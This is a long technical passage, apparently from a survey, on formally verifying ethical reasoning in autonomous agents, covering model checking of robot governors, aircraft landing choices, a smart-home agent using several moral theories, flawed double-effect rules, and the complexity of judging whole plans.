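The three formulas cannot detect this, because each applies only when the robot has chosen a task. A governor that never chose anything would satisfy all of them, while the robot allowed a human to come to harm through inaction. The team therefore needed a fourth property, that the module eventually selects a task:

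◇(B(current(task1)) ∨ B(current(task2)) ∨ B(current(task3)))

As printed, the ◇ applies only to task 1, so a governor that later chose task 2 would fail, but the text makes the intended meaning clear. AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the answers were contradictory and the module selected nothing.

Bremner and colleagues responded by restricting the environment. They assumed that each separate comparison and the overall ranking are transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

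The second assumption does not follow from the first. Suppose task 1 is safer for the human than task 2, and task 3 ties with both on safety. For the robot's order, task 2 ranks first, task 3 second and task 1 last. Both comparisons are transitive, but overall, task 1 beats task 2 on the human's safety, task 2 beats task 3 on the order, and task 3 beats task 1 on the order.

The thresholds prevent this on the robot. Task 3 can tie with task 1 or task 2 on the human's safety only if both tasks in the pair keep the human beyond the threshold distance. If task 3 ties with both, then all three tasks keep the human beyond that distance, so task 1 and task 2 also tie. Excluding such cases therefore does not weaken the proof, if the robot calculates its comparisons correctly. Bremner and colleagues informally prove their assumptions and suggest that a monitor could check them while the robot is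 working.

Under these assumptions, AJPF verified all four properties for three tasks. The fourth property took about three days to verify. The table gives the results for the other three properties, obtained on a 3.4 GHz iMac with 8 GB of memory.

| Property | Two tasks | Three tasks, with restricted answers |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
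| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States for each property | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three. But the module compares those three with the tasks already proposed, and in the rescue experiments it had five to choose from. Five tasks make ten pairs, which gives 27¹⁰ (about 200 trillion) combinations of answers for the three laws if the answers are unrestricted. A fault that appears only with four or five tasks seems unlikely, since the module compares tasks in pairs and selects one that beats all the others. However, this is inferred from the program's design, and the model checker did not prove it.

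### Five trials with walking robots

The team tested the governor on NAO robots, which are small humanoids. One robot carried the governor, and another played the human and walked half as fast. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. The robot playing the human stopped if the first robot came within half a metre.

| Trial | Situation | What the robot did |
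|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The human stands still; the robot's own goal is A | Went to B |
| Obedience | The human stands still and has ordered the robot to A | Went to A |
| Rescue | The human walks towards A; the robot's goal is B | Stopped the human, then went to B |
| Rescue against orders | The human walks towards A and has ordered the robot there too | Stopped the human, then went to A |
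| Rescue with the fourth rule | As in the first rescue, with smaller danger zones | Stopped the human closer to A, then went to B |

The robot obeyed the laws in every trial. In the first rescue, three of the five tasks would have let the human come too close to A. The other two were interception points, and the robot chose the one further from A for its own safety. It reached the human from the side because the simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong, but it updated its plan about once a second and still arrived in time. In the last trial, the fourth rule led it to choose a later interception point, where it would have longer to wait, and it met the human directly on the path.

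Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each kind, which they describe as representative of several. They give no success rate to compare with the 58% from 2014. The trials therefore show that the governor can work on a physical robot, but not how reliably.

They believe that theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, and add that the setting was a simple laboratory test. The proof covers only the decision module, not the simulator, the planner or the Python code that calculates the comparisons. Dennis and Fisher also stressed in 2024 that the check did not establish whether anyone would want a robot with these priorities. In 2025, Winfield wrote that ethical robots were still not in use outside research.

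None of the five trials put two people in danger, the situation that caused dithering in 2014. Asimov's laws do not determine whom to save, and the verified formulas do not rule out dithering because they test each choice separately. The governor makes a new choice about every second, so a robot could turn back and forth between two people until both came to harm and still satisfy all four properties.

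Another formula could require the robot to continue any rescue it has started. But this formula would fail if the environment could reverse every comparison from one moment to the next, because the governor would then have to change its choice. To prove it, the team would need to limit how quickly the comparisons can change, which would require assumptions about how people and robots move.

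## What if the ethical rules change, or are themselves mistaken?

Most of the proofs described so far compare an agent's choices with the agent's own rules, so they would succeed even if the rules were bad. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that a programmer can implement the rules wrongly, or the rules can fail to express what people value. In 2024 they distinguished two kinds of property that match these errors. One kind tests whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, and the other tests the rules themselves in scenarios where people agree on the answer.

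Engineers distinguish verification (did we build the system correctly?) from validation (did we build the correct system?). A model checker can help with both. Verification compares the agent with its own policy, while validation compares it with people's judgement.

Dennis's 2023 slides add a group of "sanity checks" for safety requirements and legal limits that should hold whatever theory the agent uses.

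### Sixteen emergency landings

The group checked both kinds of property on the aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. According to the slides, they ran one search using anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns, and confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. This check was wider than the one published in 2013, in which the planner always returned the same three plans.

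Another search tested the rules. It used four landing sites with fixed annotations and varied only which of them were available. The policy ranked harming people as the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Landing among people violates the concern at the top, landing on the road or among power lines violates only the one at the bottom, and landing in the empty field violates nothing. Four sites give 2⁴ = 16 combinations:

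| Available sites | Combinations | Landing the plan order selects |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| No empty field; the road but not the power lines | 2 | Road |
| No empty field; the power lines but not the road | 2 | Power lines |
| No empty field; both the road and the power lines | 2 | Either |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |
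| None | 1 | No plan |

The property about the road has to name the empty field. In the slides, the aircraft lands on the road only if "no field" is available. Taken literally, this would forbid the road whenever the field with people was available.

Testing the agent in a specific scenario can reveal a flaw in the policy that checking the agent against the policy cannot. For example, the policy ranks the road and the power lines equally, so either choice passes a check of the plan order, although a pilot would presumably choose the road. But if the agent chose the power lines, it would violate the property "land among the power lines only if the road is unavailable", and the designers would learn from the counterexample that their four concerns are too coarse.

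### A smart home with changing values

Whether a rule is right can also depend on the time. People need light in the evening but not while they sleep, so a house that saves electricity should treat darkness differently at different hours. Ethan allows a separate policy for each context, but its designers did not work out how the agent would obtain those policies. In 2021, Dennis and colleagues proposed a way to do this and built it into Juno, a BDI agent that runs a smart home.

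Juno uses a software library called HERA to make its ethical judgements. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel designed HERA to assess the same action under several moral theories (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, 2017). A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. It also contains rules about what causes what, called mechanisms. For example, people can see if it is day or the lights are on. The designer then adds values, such as each consequence's utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Dennis and colleagues call an agent's values and rules its ethical encoding.

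Each context in Juno consists of a guard formula and an update. When the guard is true, the update changes the encoding. In an introductory example, having the lights off is always worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening, and 0 at night. Suppose a light is on and the agent considers switching it off:

- In the evening, switching it off leaves people in the dark. The total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent leaves it on.
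- At night, darkness does no harm. The total is 1, so the agent switches it off.
- By day, people can still see without the lamp. The total is again 1, so the agent switches it off.

Juno repeats the following cycle:

1. It takes in new perceptions and drops those that no longer hold.
2. It infers further beliefs from them.
3. It goes back to a default model and applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
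4. It passes the result to HERA, which returns the permissible actions. Juno selects one of them, or does nothing if there are none.
5. It carries out the action.
6. It removes beliefs that the action has dealt with, such as an obligation it has now met.

Juno has to return to the default model because updates can add facts and goals but cannot remove them. The day context adds the fact that people can see. If Juno applied the night update to the daytime model, that fact would remain, even though people can't see in the dark.

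Several guards can be true at once, as when there is a fire at night. Dennis and colleagues require any two contexts that can overlap to agree on every value they both set, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. The designer therefore has to remove every conflict in advance, which avoids the problem of Ethan's overlapping policies but doesn't solve it. The team left conflicting contexts to future work.

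A change can also come in the middle of a task. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's consent changes while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The new consent rules out outdoor tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring, so the controller gets stuck. An automatic check of the rules found this conflict. Juno's actions are single steps, so its case study doesn't test such interruptions.

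### The games console under two theories

In the main case study, Juno can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The children are quiet when they play on the console. The interesting case is when the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents.

The utilitarian version permits only the actions whose consequences have the highest total utility. A quiet house has positive utility in both cases, so Juno turns on the console whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents.

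The Kantian version implements Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. In HERA, a person is a means if some consequence that the goal depends on helps or harms them, and an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. An action is permissible only if everyone who is a means is also an end.

If the parent wants to watch television, the children are a means, because the plan works by keeping them occupied. They are not an end, because they gain nothing from the parent's viewing. The Kantian version therefore leaves the console off, even in the evening, when the children are allowed screen time. If the parent wants to wrap presents, the goal benefits the children too, so Juno turns the console on.

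The Kantian rule only forbids actions. On an evening with no emergency, it permits every action, including an unnecessary evacuation. The team therefore used the utilitarian version to choose among the actions the Kantian rule permitted.

The difference over the console depends on a single entry in the model, which records that children benefit when a parent wraps presents but not when a parent watches television. Dennis and colleagues concede that this is debatable. If a designer decided that children benefit from a rested parent, the Kantian house would turn on the console for television as well. With either entry, the reasoner would pass any check that it follows its rules.

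### A fire property that both versions satisfy

Users can find out by trial and error whether they like a new setting for the games console, but not whether the house still evacuates in a fire. The team therefore verified a safety property:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

D(evacuate) means that the agent tries to evacuate the house. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to do so. AJPF checked every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, and proved the property for the utilitarian and Kantian versions.

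The formula contains no utilities and does not refer to either theory, so a user who changes the encoding can run the same check again. However, it is weaker than a fire officer would want, because "eventually" sets no deadline and a house that waited an hour would still satisfy it.

### The house that would not evacuate

The team gave Juno a third theory, the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians will die, while the other kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Only the first acts permissibly,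 even if both kill the same number.

With this principle, the house did not evacuate in a fire after dark. Dennis and Fisher first described the failure in 2024, partly because the Juno team could not agree on how to resolve it.

In their simplified model, the agent can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The lights being on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. People leave only if the agent attempts an evacuation and they can see. During a fire they are safe only if they leave. At night, the options come out as follows:

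| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 |
| Lights only | No | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt in the dark | No | 0 |
| Lights and evacuation attempt | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

HERA's version of the principle permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
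4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The total utility of the consequences is positive.

The first three options fail condition 5. Turning on the lights and evacuating passes it easily but fails condition 4. In HERA, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on, a bad consequence with a utility of −1, is therefore a means to people's safety. No option is permissible, so Juno does nothing.

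By day, people can see without the lights, so a designer who tested the house only in daylight would not discover the problem. The fire property covers day and night, and its counterexample would be a fire in the dark.

Condition 4 would also stop the house from turning on the lights on an ordinary evening for someone who wanted to read. In the fuller model on Dennis's slides, being able to see has a utility of 2 in some contexts, so turning them on is again a bad means to a good end.

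The printed model has two further problems. It lists the lights being on, which has negative utility, as an intended consequence, so it violates condition 2. The only other intended consequence is that people leave the house, which has no utility of its own in the simplified model, so condition 3 fails too. Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4 alone, which is correct if the agent intends people's safety and only uses the lights. These mistakes strengthen their case, since experts wrote this short model to illustrate one hidden mistake and it seems to contain two more.

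The agent followed its rules exactly. A proof that it performs only permissible actions would succeed, because Juno is supposed to do nothing when no action is permissible. The stakeholders, the people affected by the system, might well have approved the model too, since each line looks like common sense: lights use electricity, people need to see to get out, and it is wrong to do harm as a means to an end. Even with their approval, the house would still have left them in a fire. Yet some designers argue that once stakeholders have approved explicit rules like these, the system is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

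### Moving the cost of the lights

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards a repair that treats electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights have a utility of 0, and the electricity they use has a utility of −1. If the lights could shine without electricity, people would still get out, so the electricity use is a side effect rather than a means, which satisfies condition 4. The repair also satisfies condition 2, because the agent no longer intends anything bad. The printed model would still fail condition 3 until someone listed people's safety among the intended consequences.

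An illustrative model in the 2021 paper already attached the negative utility to electricity in this way. But other small negative utilities can cause the same failure. On the slides, leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Because leaving is a means to safety, condition 4 would then forbid evacuation even by day. Juno's fire context prevents this by setting the utility of leaving to 0, so the evacuation depends on one line in a context update.

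The repair also shows how much the verdict depends on how the designer draws the model. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tries to get Mr Smith, an elderly man, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in a junkyard if it fails to motivate him. His false belief has a utility of −1. It leads him to exercise, which makes him healthy, and his health has a utility of +5. The principle forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. But a designer could split the false belief in the same way as the lights, into a neutral belief that motivates Mr Smith and a separate harm of being deceived that plays no part in motivating him. The lie would then satisfy all five conditions.

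Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It is hard to say when a harm is a side effect of the means and when it is so close to the means that it counts as part of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. Separating electricity from light seems reasonable, while separating deception from false belief seems like cheating, but HERA's conditions do not distinguish the two cases.

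Another repair would be to limit condition 4 to serious harms. Philosophers generally apply the principle to harms such as death, and they accept that a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life. A house that applied the condition only to serious harms could turn on the lights without any change to the causal model. The designer would then have to decide which harms are serious. The utilities in the two examples can't be used to decide this, because the lights and the lie both have a utility of −1.

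### Would better elicitation be enough?

One reply is that the house failed because its designers didn't work out carefully enough what people wanted, a process called requirements elicitation. If they had, they would have noticed the problem with the lights. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because people care more about surviving a fire than about saving electricity, and a single question about a fire at night would have revealed the problem.

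Recent work on care robots suggests that elicitation helps but also needs automatic checking. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give an example in which stakeholders turn principles such as autonomy into precise rules. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes. This respects people who have slipped and want no fuss, but it would leave an unconscious person without help because they cannot assent.

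An automatic check found no run in which the robot was allowed to call for help for an unresponsive person. The repair limits the ban to people who can respond, so the robot must also be able to tell whether they can, for instance by asking if they are okay. A second check found that the ban could stop the robot from calling for help if a smoke alarm went off soon after a fall. Shortening the ban to one minute removed that conflict.

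In both cases people wrote sensible rules and a tool found what the rules implied. But the tool could find the case of the unconscious person only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to summon help for someone in that state. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that lets stakeholders enter such rules and check them for five kinds of fault, including conflicts and rules that permit or forbid too much. Its developers have reported only a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, so there is little evidence yet on how many serious mistakes such tools catch.

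Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, consider a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept this, or try again now or later. Its rules passed verification, which checked for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundant rules. Dyoub and Lisi then validated the rules against a reference model representing domain experts' knowledge, and found that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

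Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and rule, then ran two test cases. In one, the reference required a confidence above 0.7 that the robot should try again later, but the rules gave only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's model still contains errors. But by then the robot's rules had the same certainty values as the reference's rules, so the reference's own rules did not produce the answer the reference required. Validation can show that the rules and the expected answers disagree, but people have to decide which to change.

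Dennis and Fisher accept that rigorous elicitation may help, but point out that it is not always possible. Some systems will learn their users' values after deployment, so nobody can approve their rankings in advance. They suggest that such an agent store what it learns as explicit rules, re-verify them against standard scenarios while it is in use, and raise a warning if they conflict with standard ethics.

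Lindner and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither. It starts by assigning each possibility a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for criticism. After seeing one person praise a cake and another condemn a death, it still assigns a probability of 0.2 to killing being permissible under utilitarianism. Testing the robot on a standard scenario in which killing is always wrong would reveal this problem long before the robot had enough observations to rule out killing being permissible.

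### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

Scenario checks work for fires because people agree on what the agent should do, but many of the best-known examples in machine ethics are dilemmas on which people disagree. In the runaway trolley problem, which comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher note that people do not agree on the answers to many such problems, and that small changes in the description can change their views. Without that agreement, nobody can write a formula for "the agent does the right thing".

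Lindner and colleagues ran three dilemmas through HERA: the trolley, Mr Smith's robot, and an overloaded boat that will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. They used utilitarianism, double effect, and the Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none.

| Dilemma | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
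|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Must divert it | May divert it or not | May divert it |
| Boat | Must throw the person overboard | Must throw the person overboard | May throw the person overboard |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Must lie | May lie or not | Must not lie |

The result for the boat under double effect may be surprising. By HERA's definition, throwing the heaviest person overboard does not cause their death, because they would drown anyway when the boat sank.

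Lindner and colleagues suggest that an action is likely to be acceptable to more people if several theories permit it. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but all three theories permit throwing someone off the boat, which would still horrify many people. Checking whether the programmed theories agree therefore doesn't replace asking people what they find acceptable.

A model checker can still prove that an agent follows utilitarianism or double effect even if no one has decided which is right. Lindner and colleagues propose that a robot whose ethical theories conflict should hesitate and ask people what they think, and *Formal Raising* recommends reporting a tie instead of hiding it behind an arbitrary choice. These are good policies for a care robot that has time to wait for an answer. But an aircraft running out of fuel has to land, so someone must set its priorities beforehand.

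If stakeholders cannot agree on those priorities, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a legitimate and even positive outcome. That is sensible for many systems, but cancelling also has drawbacks. People who live alone would have no robot that calls for help when they fall, whichever consent rule it might have followed.

Formal rules make it easier to locate a disagreement. Two institutions can use the same reasoning program with different priorities, and anyone can see that only one ranks privacy above transparency. *Formal Raising* accepts that this exposes the dispute without settling it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a certificate can lead people to expect more safety than an incomplete specification provides. It also recommends public libraries of specifications that record who wrote each version, because whoever writes a specification has power over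 what the agent may do.

Dennis and colleagues raise the same concern in the ethics statement of their Juno paper. They ask who takes part in choosing an agent's values, who is left out, and when society's values should override those of an individual user. In their smart-home example, the parents would presumably choose the settings, including the one that records whether the children benefit when a parent watches television.

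## What if the agent is wrong about its options or their consequences?

An agent with good ethical rules can still do harm if it overlooks a plan or misjudges one. Suppose an aircraft lands on a road "because it had no better option". This could mean any of three things:

1. No better plan exists. Nothing the aircraft could have done from where it was would have been less unethical.
2. The agent knows of no better plan. A better one may exist, but not among the plans the agent has.
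3. The agent believes that every other plan it knows is at least as bad.

The published proofs establish only the third claim. Their formulas refer to the agent's beliefs about which plans apply, which plans it has tried, and what concerns each plan would violate.

Claim 1 can be false even when claims 2 and 3 are true. Suppose a disused airstrip lies behind the next hill, but the planner's map does not show it. The agent never receives a plan for landing there, so it lands on the road.

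Now suppose the planner does offer an empty field, but mistakes the scarecrows in it for people. The agent believes landing there would be worse and again chooses the road. Claim 3 is still true, but claim 2 is false, because the agent knew of the field and the field was better.

Claim 3 can also be false when the other two are true. A faulty agent might believe that the field is empty when it is full of people, and choose the road anyway. It would fail the check but still make the best choice by luck.

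Two assumptions would close the gaps between the claims, but neither is safe to make. If the annotations are accurate, claim 3 implies claim 2. If the planner also always supplies a plan at least as good as any the aircraft could carry out, claim 2 implies claim 1.

### Plans the agent never receives

An Ethan agent can lack a better plan even when its planner could supply one, because it calls its planner only after its ordinary plans have run out. In the intruder scenario, it turns right first, even when the oncoming aircraft is banking to its own left and a left turn would be safer. It has no plan for turning left and requests one only if it survives the right turn. The formulas still hold, because the right turn has no annotation and there is nothing to compare it with.

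In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher observe that most ethical reasoners only veto or rank options that other software suggests. The first consequence engine from Bristol evaluated every move on a list that covered the robot's surroundings. For practical reasons, a later version received only a few options, which the robot's control software generated. Dennis and Fisher conclude that the control software was implicitly using ethical considerations. Part of the ethical choice was therefore made outside the component that a model checker would examine.

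Sometimes the missing option is to ask a question. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot that helps someone who smokes at home. People are entitled to smoke at home, but society also tries to tell them about the risks. The robot could check that the person knows the risks and then not interfere. If its only plans were to intervene or do nothing, a proof could show that it chose the better of the two, even though asking first would have been better than either.

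### Annotations with mistakes

One missing entry in an annotation can reverse a choice. In the low-fuel example, the violations at ranks 5 to 1 were 01010 for the road and 01111 for the field with power lines, and the agent chooses the plan with the smaller number. If the planner's map wrongly marks the power lines as disused, the planner leaves out the damage to critical infrastructure at rank 4. The field's row becomes 00111, which is smaller than 01010, so the aircraft lands among live power lines even though a proof that the agent follows the plan order still holds.

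The agent cannot notice the omission because Ethan's rules use the closed-world assumption, under which anything the agent cannot derive from its beliefs counts as false. If a violation is missing from the list, the agent therefore assumes that the plan does not commit it.

Listing every conceivable risk would not solve the problem, because a false entry can make the agent reject a good plan, as the scarecrows did. To guarantee a correct choice, the chosen plan's annotation must include every concern the plan would really violate, and the rejected plans' annotations must not include any concern those plans would respect. The choice is still correct if a rejected plan is worse than its annotation suggests, or if the chosen plan is better. But the planner doesn't know which plan the agent will choose, so it has to avoid both omissions and false entries in every annotation.

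### Who supplies the annotations?

Dennis and Fisher found that published case studies mostly avoided this question by either using very simple methods to gather evidence or relying on an "oracle" that supplied the facts in a suitable form. For example, the designers of Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons gave it the information it needed at the start of each scenario. They called it a major assumption that the system could tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war".

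Arkin later adapted the governor to help people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers can misread them. The governor looks for cues such as raised voices and responds with words or gestures. Even with flawless rules, it can respond wrongly if a caregiver is speaking loudly because the patient is hard of hearing.

No single method can supply all the annotations. A simulator can predict collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can establish risks to a person's free will, or to privacy within a family. They propose a separate "evidential reasoner" for each kind of ethical concern, which would pass its findings to an "ethical arbiter" that makes the choice. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by model checking. They would assess the accuracy of the evidential reasoners separately, which model checking cannot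 do and which looks harder. Dennis and Fisher say that this design does not solve the problems they describe.

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) begins with an agent that knows all its possible decisions and all their effects. For such an agent, the three claims about the road would be equivalent. The paper then discusses why real agents lack this knowledge. Designers choose and calibrate the sensors, decide how to interpret the readings, and select which facts to represent. The model treats those facts as certain, and nobody can work out every consequence of a decision.

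The main example shows how much the designers' inputs matter. An enemy missile is heading for a supply shed near civilians, and a military drone is on its way to destroy the launcher. The drone can either block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave an ammunition factory exposed to the next attack, or destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians.

- The utilitarian version gives no answer until the designers rank human lives above goods. It then requires the drone to block the missile.
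- The version based on double effect forbids blocking the missile, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians.
- Whether double effect permits destroying the launcher depends on how the designers compare harms with benefits. It does if the harm to the civilians only has to be proportionate to one of the benefits, such as saving the factory. It does not if the harm has to be proportionate to each benefit, including keeping the drone intact.

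A proof that the drone follows its rules would succeed with any of these inputs. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that writing the inputs down at least lets people identify the subjective choices.

### False perceptions

Missing information can also prevent the ethical reasoning from starting. In the brake-failure program published by Dennis and colleagues, the agent infers that all is well whenever it does not believe that the brakes have failed. If the sensor that should report the failure is broken, the agent therefore proceeds with an ordinary take-off without requesting or comparing alternatives.

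The program for the intruder scenario has the same weakness, because neither the agent nor the model distinguishes between the intruder leaving and the sensor losing track of it.

The agent's choices are still correct for any combination of reports. To draw conclusions about the world, engineers have to add assumptions about the sensors. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes this for the robot that searches for earthquake survivors. In symbols, the argument could run as follows:

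- Proved by model checking: □(B(can_leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty)))
- Assumed about the sensors: □(B(found) → found) and □(B(area_empty) → area_empty)
- Conclusion: □(B(can_leave) → (found ∨ area_empty))

The conclusion means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it has in fact found someone or the area is empty. The conclusion no longer follows if rubble hides a survivor from the sensors, because that makes the second assumption false. Engineers can test the assumptions separately, for example by hiding dummies under rubble.

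Weaker assumptions lead to weaker conclusions that apply in more situations. Fisher, Dennis and Webster first assumed that a satellite's manoeuvres always work, at least as far as its agent can tell. They could then prove that from some point on, the agent always believes the satellite is on its path. When they allowed for thrusters that break beyond repair, they could prove only that the agent either reaches this state or informs ground control of a problem. Some proof attempts failed and revealed bugs. One bug could make the satellite try to move to two places at once if a message arrived during a manoeuvre.

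### Harmless steps towards a bad choice

An agent can also be right about every plan it compares and still end up with only bad ones. Suppose an aircraft flies past an airfield because it has enough fuel to continue, and doing so violates no ethical concern. Later its fuel runs low, and the best remaining landing site is a road. The aircraft passes the check because each choice was the least unethical at the time, although landing at the airfield would have avoided the damage caused by landing on the road. The robot in the grid lost its safe path to human 2 in the same way. Dennis and Fisher explained in 2024 that the smart home's reasoner is also short-sighted, because it considers only states that the agent can reach with a single action.

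Lindner and Nebel, two of HERA's designers, worked out with Robert Mattmüller how to judge a whole sequence of actions. Their paper *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) describes a planning problem by its initial state, its goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. Some events, such as a runaway trolley moving forward, happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. Every action and every fact has a utility, and a fact with negative utility is a harm. The value of a plan is the total utility of the facts in its final state.

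They define six principles, and work out how hard it is to check a plan against each:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher utility than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | each harm in its final state would remain if the agent skipped any one or more of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
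| Asimovian | no alternative plan would avoid any of the harms in its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in its final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and its final utility is positive | co-NP-complete |

A fact is a means to a goal if removing that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving the goal.

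Suppose a robot has to free someone from a locked room and can do so only by breaking the door. A broken door has a utility of −1 and the person's safety has a utility of +10. None of the robot's actions is bad in itself.

| Stage of the plan | Door | Person | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | intact | trapped | 0 |
| Break the door | broken | trapped | −1 |
| Carry the person out | broken | safe | 9 |
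| Repair the door | intact | safe | 10 |

A utilitarian robot that judged one action at a time would never start the plan, because breaking the door lowers utility from 0 to −1, while doing nothing keeps it at 0. The plan as a whole is permissible because it ends at 10, the highest utility the robot can reach. The do-no-harm principle also forbids breaking the door as a single action but permits the whole plan, because no harm remains at the end.

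Surprisingly, double effect permits the rescue only if the agent repairs the door. If the door stays broken, the principle forbids the rescue because the damage was a means to the person's safety. Repairing the door removes this objection, because the definition considers only harms still present in the final state. Lindner and colleagues accept that their do-no-harm principle allows harm that the agent later heals. This is reasonable for a door, but less so for a robot that breaks someone's arm and then sets it. They suggest that designers who disagree add a fact such as "someone was hurt", which stays true once the harm has occurred.

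Judging whole plans also rules out flying past the airfield. Both the utilitarian and the Asimovian principle forbid that flight because it ends with damage that an earlier landing would have avoided. But the Asimovian principle is too strict for a real dilemma, because it considers each harm separately. With only the three sites from the low-fuel scenario, it forbids landing on the road because landing among people would spare the infrastructure, and forbids landing among people because landing on the road would spare them. Lindner and colleagues find the same result in the trolley problem, where the principle permits no plan.

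### The cost of judging whole plans

The do-no-harm principle is hard to check because actions can cause harm in combination. Suppose a robot opens two valves, either of which would flood a room. Leaving one closed would not prevent the flood, so neither action seems to make a difference, but leaving both closed would prevent it. A checker may therefore have to consider every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. "Co-NP-complete" means roughly that it is easy to confirm a violation once someone points out the right subset, but that nobody knows a method that rules out violations quickly in every case.

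The utilitarian and Asimovian principles require searching through everything the agent could do instead, not just parts of its plan. Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution was already known to be PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Lindner and colleagues show that the utilitarian check is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. They take an arbitrary planning problem and add two rewards worth 1 each. The agent can collect the first at any time, but the second only after reaching the original problem's goal. The plan "collect the first reward" ends with a utility of 1. It is permissible only if the agent can't reach a state with a utility of 2, which means only if the original problem has no solution. A fast way to check this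 plan would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the original problem has a solution.

The utilitarian check corresponds to claim 1, that no better plan exists, within the model. In the worst case, even an agent with a perfect model may be unable to establish this claim in time, though small problems can be easy. Ethan avoids this difficulty by comparing only the few plans it has received. Each annotation covers a whole plan, and Lindner and colleagues regard the approach as consequentialist because it judges plans by their outcomes. It does not evaluate the series of plans an agent adopts over time or consider whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

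The definitions assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions and when outside events will happen. Judging whole plans makes the agent less short-sighted, but doesn't give it this knowledge.

### Acting for the right reasons

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend all these gaps by arguing that nobody can predict the world exactly. They try to prove only that the agent never knowingly chooses something bad, and leave the accuracy of its beliefs to testing, simulation and explicit assumptions about the environment.

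They express the idea in a formula, where I(p) means that the agent intends p:

B(p → ◇bad) → ¬I(p)

The agent must not intend p if it believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad. This rule covers later consequences, provided the agent foresees them. But as an absolute ban, it would stop the low-fuel aircraft from intending any landing. A comparative version, proposed for future work, would forbid the agent from choosing a course that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options.

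They also argue that the public cares whether a robot caused harm deliberately or by accident, and that few safeguards could protect people from a "vindictive" robot. After an accident, investigators can rule out a deliberate choice of the worse plan if the proof is sound and the robot ran the verified program. They can then look at the sensors, the map and the planner.

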